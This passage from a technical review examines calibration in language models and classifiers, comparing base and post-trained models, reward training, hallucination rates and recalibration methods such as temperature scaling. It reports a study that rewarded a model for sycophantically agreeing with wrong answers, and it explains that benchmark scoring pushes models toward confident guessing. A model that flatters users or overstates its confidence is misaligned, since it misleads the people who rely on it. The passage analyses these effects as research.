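Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The largest, with 52 billion parameters (adjustable weights), was well calibrated when it only had to choose from lettered options. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. It also depended heavily on the question format. Replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made the models less accurate and less calibrated.

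For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model propose an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true. They called the resulting probability P(True), the measure on which Gemma later did so well. P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt contained examples of such judgments, and less so without them. The team also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. On unfamiliar kinds of task, these predictions were informative but poorly calibrated.

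The same work includes a brief look at post-trained models, which seemed miscalibrated. Dividing all their logits by a single constant made them fairly well calibrated on several tests, so post-training had mostly distorted the scale of the probabilities, at least for those models.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the contrast famous with two calibration curves, drawn from part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The base model's curve lay almost on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE rose to 0.074. Loss of knowledge is an unlikely cause, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried. OpenAI did not publish the details of its training, so outsiders could not tell which step worsened calibration.

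### How predicting tokens can calibrate answers

Pretraining optimizes token probabilities, so their calibration is not very surprising. It is less obvious why a model should also be calibrated about the meaning of a whole response, since the same answer can be worded in many ways. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple propose an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* and test it on a large scale. They start from the link between calibration and the absence of simple corrections that would lower the loss.

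Suppose a base model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on each question in a set, but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering that probability to 60% would reduce its log loss by about 0.023 per question. If this correction is easy to learn, the model should already have learned it during pretraining.

The difficulty is that the model can only change the probabilities of tokens, one step at a time. Take the question of which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, and suppose the model's response can begin in three ways:

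| First token | Probability | Chance that the response will mean Paris | Probability after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 40% | 100% | 34% |
| "It" | 40% | 75% | 39% |
| "London" | 20% | 0% | 27% |

The overall probability of Paris is $0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.7$. To lower it to 60%, the model has to multiply the probability of every response that means Paris by 9/14, then rescale all the responses so that their probabilities add up to 1. For a first token $t$ with probability $p(t)$, the new probability is

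$$p'(t) = p(t)\,\frac{1-\tfrac{5}{14}\,g(t)}{1-\tfrac{5}{14}\times 0.7},$$

where $g(t)$ is the chance that a response beginning with $t$ will mean Paris. (The correction makes a right answer less likely here, but it lowers the average loss over the whole set of questions.)

The right adjustment to "It" therefore depends on how the model would continue after writing "It". Nakkiran and colleagues proved that if a model can compute these chances, a small addition to the model is enough to make the correction. They did not prove that training finds such corrections, but assuming it does leads to a testable prediction. A model trained on log loss should be calibrated if it can estimate, before it starts to write, how likely it is to give each answer, even if it cannot identify the right one.

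To test this, they ran more than 650 evaluations of open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions: school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA), and factual questions selected to be hard for older OpenAI models (SimpleQA). The prompts asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics, step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. For each question they sampled 50 responses and used the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. In the full-sentence tests and outside mathematics, a separate language model helped identify responses with the same meaning.

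Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered with a phrase or a sentence. Size made no clear difference, whereas Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated. The two results are compatible because Kadavath's team measured the probabilities of lettered options instead.

Base language models are more consistently calibrated than image classifiers. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to how developers decide when to stop training. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, while developers of classifiers often watched only the error rate and kept training. This explanation fits the networks in the previous section, whose log loss on new images grew while their error rates kept falling.

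Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. The most informative comparison is between three versions of Mistral 7B. The first was the base model. The second had also been trained with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate sample responses, again by minimizing log loss. The third was then trained further with *direct preference optimization*, which uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The third was significantly miscalibrated, and the first two were better calibrated.

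This is what the theory predicts, since only the last step stops using log loss. But the evidence comes from a single family of models, and supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis that named instruction tuning and synthetic training data as main causes of miscalibration. Log loss on sample responses rewards a model for matching the samples, which may be worded more confidently than the model's knowledge justifies.

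### Reasoning before answering

Base models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned before answering. Suppose the right answer appears in 60% of the samples and the wrong answers are scattered over many different numbers. The most common answer will then be right almost every time, although the model's confidence in it is only 60%. Raising that answer's probability would lower the loss, but to do so the model would have to predict where its reasoning would lead before doing any.

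Post-trained models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the competition-level ones. Both results are consistent with the theory, which gives conditions for expecting calibration but does not predict the direction of the error when those conditions fail.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the role of foresight directly. For each of five Qwen base models and each of the three response styles, they trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, which answers the model would give to GSM8K problems. Where the add-on learned to predict the answers well, the original model tended to be well calibrated. The add-on did badly mainly in the reasoning tests, where calibration was poor. This is good support for the mechanism, though it comes from one family of models and one set of questions.

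The explanation also applies only if the questions resemble the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore suggest that even a base model could be miscalibrated on a test built from common misconceptions, such as TruthfulQA. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA, but they had shown their models the possible answers.

### Why rewards don't favor calibration

Under log loss, a model that can't do better than 70% on a question should give its leading answer a probability of 70%. Rewards create a different incentive. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and there are two possible answers, A and B, with chances of 70% and 30% of being right. If it answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, its expected reward is

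$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58 .$$

A model that always answers A earns an average reward of 0.7. Training on this reward therefore pushes the probability of A toward 100%, though A is still right only 70% of the time.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which weakens the push toward A. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting probabilities, the best policy adds $0.4/\beta$ to the logit of A, where 0.4 is the difference in expected reward between the two answers. If A starts at 70%, its probability rises to about 99% when $\beta$ is 0.1 and to 78% when $\beta$ is 1. A strong enough penalty can preserve most of the calibration, but it also limits how much the model learns from the rewards.

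An ordinary reward for correct answers gives a model no direct incentive to express its confidence accurately in words, because the reward is the same whether it writes "I'm 60% sure" or "I'm certain". Training on human approval may make stated confidence less accurate. Reward models trained to imitate human ratings often give higher scores to confident responses whether or not they are right, according to earlier research that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite.

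Experiments mostly show the expected effect. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on small open models and found that rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfidence. But a short round of training with bad rewards does not always noticeably worsen calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers and for using confident language. After 750 training steps, its ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions had risen only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.38$).

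Despite the paper's title, that experiment found no collapse. The model often corrected the planted errors before training began, which Sahoo attributes to its earlier instruction tuning. His "base model" therefore seems to have been post-trained already, so the result shows little about how the first post-training step affects a real base model. With only 1,000 questions, the test could also have missed a moderate change, since the 95% interval for the starting ECE alone ran from 0.075 to 0.126.

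### Were the models overconfident from the start?

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, March 2026) seems to contradict the finding that models are calibrated before reward training. The paper is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. Before this training, the starting model, Qwen3-8B, had an ECE of 0.461 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition.

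Much of the conflict comes from how the word "base" is used. Ma and colleagues use it for the model before their own training, but that was the chat version of Qwen3-8B with its extended "thinking" mode switched off. Another of their starting models was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Both had already been post-trained, so neither tests whether pretraining produces calibration.

Difficulty matters too. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, the same Qwen model had an ECE of only 0.075. An overconfident model's ECE can't exceed its error rate, so hard questions leave much more room for error. The last two columns below divide each ECE by the error rate, which gives the share of the largest possible overconfidence that the model reached if all of its calibration error was overconfidence. (AMC is the American Mathematics Competitions, an easier contest than the AIME.)

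| Test | Accuracy before and after reward training | ECE before | ECE after | Share of maximum before | Share of maximum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.7%, 90.4% | 0.075 | 0.054 | 49% | 56% |
| AMC 2023 | 63.2%, 76.1% | 0.204 | 0.160 | 55% | 67% |
| AMC 2024 | 49.4%, 63.9% | 0.329 | 0.264 | 65% | 73% |
| AIME 2024 | 27.5%, 42.5% | 0.461 | 0.370 | 64% | 64% |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0%, 29.2% | 0.486 | 0.469 | 61% | 66% |

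Most of the gap in ECE between MATH-500 and the AIME disappears on this scale. The table also helps explain why reward training lowered the ECE on every test even though Ma and colleagues report that the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The model made fewer mistakes, so its confidence could not exceed its accuracy by as much, but its overconfidence was at least as large a share of the possible maximum as before.

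They also measured confidence differently, and their method is a weak point. The figures in the table use the probability of the entire response, which falls with every additional token. For a 1,000-token solution to have a probability of 0.88, its tokens would need an average probability of about 99.99%. Perhaps the calculation averaged the token probabilities instead of multiplying them, but then the result would measure how predictable the wording was, and there would be no reason to expect it to match the chance of a right answer. There is also a problem with their separate measure of overconfidence, which is by definition one part of the ECE but is larger than the ECE in several rows of the results.

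When the model stated its confidence in words, its ECE on the 2024 AIME was even higher, at 0.534, so its severe overconfidence on these problems is unlikely to be only an artifact of one measure. In the most similar setting, Nakkiran and colleagues also found that post-trained models that reasoned before answering were overconfident on competition-level mathematics. Settling the remaining disagreement would require giving the AIME to models that have only been pretrained and measuring the agreement between their answers.

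### How post-trained models judge their own answers

The clearest recent comparison of base and post-trained models is the June 2026 study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the source of the Gemma example. They tested six open models on MMLU, using the probabilities the models assigned to the lettered options. They also separated the effect of training from that of the *chat template*, the fixed format that divides a conversation into user and assistant turns.

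| Model | ECE of base model | Post-trained, no chat template | Post-trained, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised the ECE of every model, by 13 points on average, and the template added another 3 on average. Accuracy improved each time, so the loss of calibration did not come from a loss of knowledge. *DiCal* (2026) reports the same contrast on MMLU between the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and several post-trained versions. The size of the effect varies widely. With the template, the larger Llama model's ECE about doubled, while the smaller Gemma model's rose nearly sevenfold.

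Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether post-trained models' confidence in an answer depends on who gives it. They presented the same answer either as the assistant's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked the models how likely it was to be right. Averaged over the six models, confidence was higher when the answer was the assistant's reply, by 16 points with P(True), 18 points with a stated percentage and 27 points with a scale of phrases from "very low" to "very high".

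Attributing the answer to the user also improved calibration, but this is weaker evidence of the bias than the difference in confidence between identical answers. The test asked about all four options for each question, and three were always wrong, so almost anything that made these overconfident models less confident would have improved their ECE.

Post-training doesn't seem to erase the information that a base model has about its own reliability. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity linked to confidence in base models, then added it to the activity of their post-trained versions. In all three model families tested, this changed the confidence the post-trained models stated. The pattern therefore still has an effect after post-training, and the overconfidence may arise when the model turns this internal signal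 into words. The experiment does not show that the signal is accurate when it isn't altered.

### Evidence on recent commercial models

Developers publish little about calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Many commercial services also withhold token probabilities, so outside testers usually have to prompt a model for a confidence estimate.

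ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, did this with 15 commercial models and 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, close to the 0.105 of the one person who took the test. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367 and was severely overconfident. Five of the models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by guessing at random and always stating 25%.

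The Brier score also rewards accuracy and refinement, so these rankings aren't rankings of calibration. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is more useful here. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so post-training does not have to end in overconfidence. Questions of one type were meant to be unanswerable, such as one about the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The best models sensibly stated 25% confidence on these questions but were right more often than that, so the wrong options may have been too easy to rule out. Developers have since released newer models, and these results may not apply to them.

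A newer study, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), used a much harder task. The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. After they removed unsuitable entries, 87 remained. The average forecast was 62%, but the model settled nine, or 10%.

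| Forecast | Number of conjectures | Average forecast | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. The forecasts still contained information, because about 71% of the time a conjecture that the model settled had a higher forecast than one it failed to settle. A mathematician could use them to decide what to try first, but not to estimate how many proofs to expect.

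A calibrated forecaster would pass this test even though the model chose only problems on which it was confident, because calibration has to hold at each forecast separately, including those above 50%. The request for exactly 100 problems may have inflated the forecasts. A model with only 30 good candidates would have had to overstate its chances on the rest to complete the list, and nearly half of the forecasts were in the lowest permitted band. Some of the problems also had similar proofs, so the 87 outcomes were not fully independent. Neither point comes close to explaining a gap of 51 points.

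### Hallucination is not the same as miscalibration

A language model *hallucinates* when it presents something false as fact. Hu and colleagues classify confident hallucination as a form of miscalibration, along with failures as different as stereotyped stories and needless refusals. Overconfidence makes false statements more misleading, but a single false statement cannot show miscalibration, because a calibrated model is wrong on about one in ten of the answers it gives 90% probability.

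Published "hallucination rates" measure something else again. One common version takes all the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Suppose two models each face 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 1,000 | 100 |
| Stated confidence in each answer | 60% | 95% |
| Right answers | 600 | 50 |
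| Wrong answers | 400 | 50 |
| Questions declined | 0 | 900 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 5% |
| ECE on the answers given | 0 | 0.45 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated but has the worst possible hallucination rate. Model B has a very low rate because it rarely answers, but its stated confidence is badly misleading.

Calibration can't prevent errors when a model lacks the information it needs. If a model has no information about a stranger's birthday, the calibrated forecast is about 1 in 365 for each date. If it has to name one, it will almost always be wrong. It could avoid the error by declining to answer, but according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, Adam Kalai and co-authors pointed out in 2025 that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right then has a higher expected score than declining, so training a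 model to do well on such benchmarks teaches it to guess.

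## Can a miscalibrated model be corrected after training?

Engineers can often correct a model's probabilities without changing the model. They run the model on new cases, compare its forecasts with the outcomes, and fit a function that replaces each forecast with a more accurate one. This procedure, called *recalibration*, needs only forecasts and outcomes, so it works on market prices and human judgments as well as on neural networks.

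A correction must be fitted to cases the model did not train on. A logistic regression without a penalty always has a calibration slope of 1 on its own training data, so a slope fitted to those data would change nothing, even if the model is badly overconfident about new cases. Fitting to the training data would harm a network that classifies every training image correctly, because raising its confidence always lowers the loss on those images, and the best fit would push every forecast toward 100%. In their survey *Calibration of Neural Networks*, Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023) allow engineers to reuse the cases they used to choose settings such as the length of training, but not the training cases.

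Holding out cases leaves fewer to train on. One alternative is to split the data into eight parts, train the model eight times, leaving out a different part each time, and collect its forecasts for the left-out parts. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) fitted corrections to forecasts collected this way in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*. Measuring the result requires another set of cases, because any correction looks good on the cases used to fit it.

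### Methods for yes/no events

The table lists the main methods, with $p$ for the original forecast and $q$ for the corrected one.

| Method | Corrected forecast | Numbers to fit | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $\text{logit}\,q = \text{logit}(p)/T$ | 1 | Only the scale of the logits is wrong |
| Platt scaling | $\text{logit}\,q = a + b\,\text{logit}(p)$ | 2 | The true logit is a straight line in the model's logit |
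| Beta calibration | $\text{logit}\,q = a + b\ln p - c\ln(1-p)$ | 3 | Forecasts for events and for non-events each follow a beta distribution |
| Histogram binning | $q$ = observed frequency in the bin of $p$ | One per bin | All forecasts in a bin need the same value |
| Isotonic regression | $q$ = height of the CORP curve at $p$ | Depends on the data | The true curve never falls |

John Platt devised his method in 1999 for support vector machines, which are classifiers whose scores aren't probabilities. Applied to logits, the method uses Le's equation for market prices as a correction. Temperature scaling is the special case with $a=0$ and $b=1/T$. A temperature $T$ above 1 pulls forecasts toward 50%, and one below 1 pushes them away. Engineers fit the parameters in the first three rows by maximum likelihood on the held-out cases.

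For the 200-forecast record, the best temperature is about 1.33:

| Original forecast | After temperature scaling | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.1% | 16% |
| 30% | 34.6% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 65.4% | 65% |
| 90% | 83.9% | 84% |

Adjusting the forecasts with a single number brings all five within half a percentage point of the observed frequencies. This works so well because the forecaster's errors are almost exactly proportional on the logit scale, which may not be true of real errors.

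Temperature scaling can't correct a bias, because it leaves a 50% forecast unchanged and never moves another forecast across 50%. The forecaster in an earlier section says 5% on 900 days and 55% on another 100, but the event happens on 6.7% and 40% of those days, respectively. Her best temperature is about 1.12, which lowers the 55% forecasts only to 54.5%. Platt scaling, with $a=-0.55$ and $b=0.71$, corrects both forecasts exactly.

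Neither method helps the clinic's logistic regression, whose true curve has steps at 0%, 50% and 100%. Its likelihood equations already make $a=0$ and $b=1$ the best values, so the average error of 12 percentage points remains. Isotonic regression and histogram binning can fit the steps, and with enough patients isotonic regression would remove the miscalibration entirely. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) proves that, for a class of models that fit their training data perfectly, temperature scaling works less well the more the classes overlap.

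The correction may need to be curved even when the data are simple. Suppose a model's logits follow one normal distribution for events and another for non-events. The logarithm of a normal density is quadratic, so by Bayes' rule the true logit is the difference of two quadratics. If the two distributions have the same spread, the squared terms cancel and Platt scaling is exactly right. Otherwise, Berta and colleagues show that the correction needs a term in the squared logit. They call this correction quadratic scaling.

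Beta calibration reduces to Platt scaling when $b=c$, but separate values let it adjust the two ends of the scale differently. With $a=0$, $b=1$ and $c=0.5$, for example, a forecast of 1% stays at 1%, while one of 99% falls to 91%. Beta calibration still can't produce the clinic's steps.

The more flexible methods have other weaknesses. Histogram binning gives every case in a bin the same probability, which discards the model's distinctions between them. Isotonic regression does the same wherever its fitted curve is flat, and it can output a probability of 0 or 1 on very little evidence. In the eight-forecast example used to demonstrate the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, it changes a forecast of 0.1 to 0 because of one case. If the event then happens in a new case with a forecast of 0.1, the log loss is infinite.

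*Venn–Abers* prediction avoids such extremes by running isotonic regression twice for each new case. The first run adds the case to the held-out data as a non-event and the second adds it as an event. If the two runs give it probabilities $p_0$ and $p_1$, the final forecast is

$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1}.$$

For a new forecast of 0.1 in the eight-case example, $p_0$ is 0 and $p_1$ is 0.4, so the result is about 29% instead of 0%. The large gap between $p_0$ and $p_1$ is a sign that eight cases are far too few.

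### How many labeled cases does it take?

Correcting a model helps only if it removes more error than it adds through noise. For the 200-forecast record, suppose the observed frequencies are the true ones. A perfect correction would then lower the Brier score by 0.0028. Histogram binning has to estimate the five frequencies from $n$ held-out cases, which on average raises the score by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \bar y_k(1-\bar y_k) \approx \frac{0.97}{n}.$$

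With 200 cases, binning adds 0.0049, so it would leave the forecaster worse off than no correction. It starts to help at about 350 cases. Temperature scaling adds only about $0.15/n$ with $n$ cases, so it starts to help at about 54. If all the gaps were twice as large, each method would need a quarter as many cases.

With 200 cases, the 95% interval for the temperature runs from about 1.03 to 1.89, so the right replacement for a forecast of 90% could be anywhere from 76% to 89%. Isotonic regression needs more data than temperature scaling because the data also have to determine where its steps fall. The scikit-learn documentation advises against using it with far fewer than 1,000 cases.

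### Correcting many classes at once

A classifier with $K$ classes computes a logit $z_k$ for each class and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same number first:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

With a temperature of 2, probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% become 59%, 26% and 15%. Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the model's top answers and accuracy stay the same.

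More flexible methods can correct each class separately or move probability between classes that the model confuses, such as cats and dogs:

| Method | New logit for class $k$ | Numbers to fit | With 10 classes | With 100 | With 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $z_k/T$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | $v_k z_k + b_k$ | $2K$ | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling | $\sum_j W_{kj}z_j + b_k$ | $K(K+1)$ | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |
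| Dirichlet calibration | $\sum_j W_{kj}\ln p_j + b_k$ | $K(K+1)$ | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |

Vector scaling assumes that each class needs only its own scale and offset. Matrix scaling amounts to training a new logistic regression on the old model's logits, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) points out. Dirichlet calibration uses log-probabilities instead and assumes that, within each true class, the model's predicted probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution (a many-class version of the beta distribution). It usually includes a penalty on large weights. All three methods can change which class the model ranks highest, which can raise or lower accuracy.

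Binning and isotonic regression extend to many classes by treating each class as a separate yes/no question, then rescaling the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. This rescaling can make the individual probabilities less well calibrated.

### The results of 2017

Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling as a calibration method in the same paper that exposed the overconfidence of the image classifiers of the time. These are some of their ECEs, with 15 bins:

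| Data and network | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram binning | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.255 | 0.027 | 0.050 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.132 | 0.065 | 0.024 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.022 | none | 0.044 | 0.048 |
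| News articles in 20 categories | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.046 | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.055 |

On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ResNet's expected calibration error (ECE) by more than 90%, to 0.013, by fitting a single number. The remaining error is hard to tell from perfect calibration, since chance alone could produce an ECE of nearly 0.01 on the 10,000 test images. Vector scaling learned almost the same factor for every class, so the network was overconfident mostly because its logits were too large overall. Matrix scaling had to fit 10,100 parameters from 5,000 held-out images, and it increased the ECE. On ImageNet, it did not converge.

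These ECEs cover only the probability of the top answer. A correction could do well on this measure and still give the wrong probabilities to the other 99 classes.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Berta and colleagues found a way to make matrix scaling useful. Their *structured matrix scaling* applies temperature scaling first and then fits the full matrix with a penalty on every departure from that solution. The penalty weakens as the number of held-out cases grows. The table shows the change in log loss on CIFAR-100, so negative numbers are improvements:

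| Network | Temperature | Matrix, no penalty | Dirichlet | Structured matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | −0.134 | +8.204 | +0.166 | −0.273 |
| ResNet-110 | −0.602 | +35.361 | +0.400 | −0.608 |
| Wide ResNet | −0.858 | +25.516 | +0.540 | −0.869 |

The structured matrix adds only about 1% to the gain from temperature scaling for the two deep networks, but it doubles the gain for LeNet. A plausible explanation is that the deep networks fit a finite data set too closely, which mainly inflates the logits and so makes the networks overconfident. LeNet may instead have been too small to fit the classes well and so made errors of a more complicated shape, like the clinic's regression.

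The results of temperature scaling also depend on the software. In 1,365 experiments on tabular data, the original code raised the log loss by an average of 0.028 because it sometimes failed to find the best temperature. A better implementation of the same formula lowered it by 0.015. The original authors fixed the fault after Berta and colleagues reported it.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, *CalArena*, with nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. They ranked each method by the share of other methods it beat on the Brier score, and included the uncorrected model in the ranking. On yes/no image tasks, the best method beat more than 80% of the others, and the uncorrected model beat fewer than 20%. On tabular data with older kinds of model, the figures were about 60% and 50%, so correction hardly helped. Quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on the logits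 and beta calibration did best overall on yes/no tasks, and structured matrix scaling did best with more classes. Unpenalized matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration were barely better than temperature scaling.

Histogram binning and isotonic regression often worsened the Brier score, even though they did well on ECE. ECE doesn't measure the refinement they lose, and it favors them because it also uses bins. The good results for histogram binning in 2017 are therefore somewhat suspect.

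Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, compared five correction methods on 21 kinds of classifier, using tabular data. On average, Venn–Abers prediction lowered the log loss by 14.2%, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%, while isotonic regression raised it slightly. Beta calibration helped most often, but in only 67% of cases, and Platt scaling helped in about half. Several of the strongest models usually did better with no correction. They had little miscalibration to remove, and the corrected versions also had fewer training cases, because some had to be held out.

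Platt scaling did much better in *CalArena*, possibly because the name covers two formulas. The scikit-learn version applies the straight line to the probability instead of the logit, so no choice of $a$ and $b$ leaves the forecasts unchanged. If a perfectly calibrated model's forecasts are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the best correction of this kind turns 1% into about 7%. Berta and colleagues tested both versions, and the scikit-learn version made older models' forecasts on tabular data worse.

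For a deep network with a few hundred or a few thousand held-out cases, temperature scaling is still a sensible first choice. For yes/no forecasts with more data, beta calibration or Platt scaling on the logits is safer than isotonic regression. Whichever method is used, the engineer should check that the correction improves on the uncorrected model, using cases not used to fit it.

### When conditions change

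Recalibration assumes that future forecasts will have the same errors as the held-out ones. If only the base rate changes, adding a constant to every logit corrects the forecasts. The constant is $\ln 2$ when the diagnostic model from an earlier section moves from a clinic where a third of patients are ill to one where half are. The second clinic needs to know only its overall rate of illness, not the outcome for each forecast.

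Other changes are harder to handle because nobody knows the right correction in advance. In Ovadia and colleagues' advertising experiment, a correction fitted on unaltered data made the forecasts slightly worse once the categories changed. A network needs a higher temperature for blurred photographs than for sharp ones, so a single fitted temperature can't suit both.

The AIA Forecaster, Bridgewater's system for predicting world events, gives a rare measurement of how well a correction transfers. Alur and colleagues tested several corrections on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting. The second column uses corrections fitted to other ForecastBench questions, and the third uses corrections fitted to a different collection:

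| Correction | Brier score, fitted on the same benchmark | Brier score, fitted elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 | 0.1140 |
| Platt scaling | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

Platt scaling kept about half of its gain on unfamiliar questions, while isotonic regression lost nearly all of its gain. The result comes from only one pair of benchmarks, but it is what one would expect if a simple formula picks up fewer peculiarities of the questions it was fitted to.

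### Stretching a language model's hedged forecasts

The AIA Forecaster's forecasts were too close to 50%, so they needed correcting in the opposite direction from those of most post-trained models. For example, when asked whether a swimming record that had stood for 14 years would survive another month, the language model estimated that the chance of it surviving any given week was above 99%. It then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns.

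Alur and colleagues multiply every logit by $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0.58. A 60% forecast becomes 67%, and a 90% forecast becomes 98%. They took the factor from earlier work on combining forecasts instead of fitting it to their own questions, which avoids overfitting to the test. The adjustment lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

The correction may not account for the whole gain. The complete system, which also has a supervising agent that resolves disagreements between runs, has the same score of 0.1076. With the supervisor but no correction, the score was 0.1125, so the correction probably improved it by 0.005 to 0.006.

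Alur and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes language models hedge. Another likely cause is that the system averages ten forecasts for each question, and averages of partly independent forecasts tend to be underconfident. The median forecast of human experts on the same questions supports this explanation, because its best factor was 1.72, almost exactly the same as the system's. Such a factor would harm the calibration of a model that is already overconfident.

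### Correcting a language model without labels

Labeled answers are expensive for many of the questions people ask language models, such as medical ones. Several recent methods use the base model as a reference instead of labeled answers, because it is often well calibrated. The simplest method runs both models on the same unlabeled questions and chooses the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's.

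Setting a post-trained model's temperature to match its base model's confidence works badly when the two models prefer different answers. Suppose the post-trained model gives B a probability of 90%, while the base model gives A 60% and B 20%. Matching the base model would require a very high temperature, even if post-training had taught the model that B is right. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) found that such questions push the temperature too high and leave the model underconfident. Its method, DACA, sets the temperature using only the questions on which the two models agree.

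That can mean discarding a lot of data. *SupportCal* (2026) reports median disagreement rates of 29% on a set of medical questions and 47% on a set of mathematics questions. Adding some of the discarded questions back improved calibration, but adding all of them at full weight made it worse again. Giving each question its own weight prevented this.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, observed that when the pre-trained and post-trained models agree on an answer, their internal processing is similar at every layer, and the post-trained model is just more confident at the end. When they disagree, their processing diverges sharply at some middle layer. The paper's method, Dual-Align, uses both kinds of question but treats them differently. Where the processing is similar, it matches the models' final probabilities.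 Where the processing diverges, it compares how evenly each model's support for its own answer is spread over the later layers, and chooses the temperature that makes the two patterns alike. Dual-Align still produces one temperature for all questions, so the model's answers don't change.

Dual-Align greatly reduced the ECE on multiple-choice questions:

| Post-trained model | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align |
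|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 |
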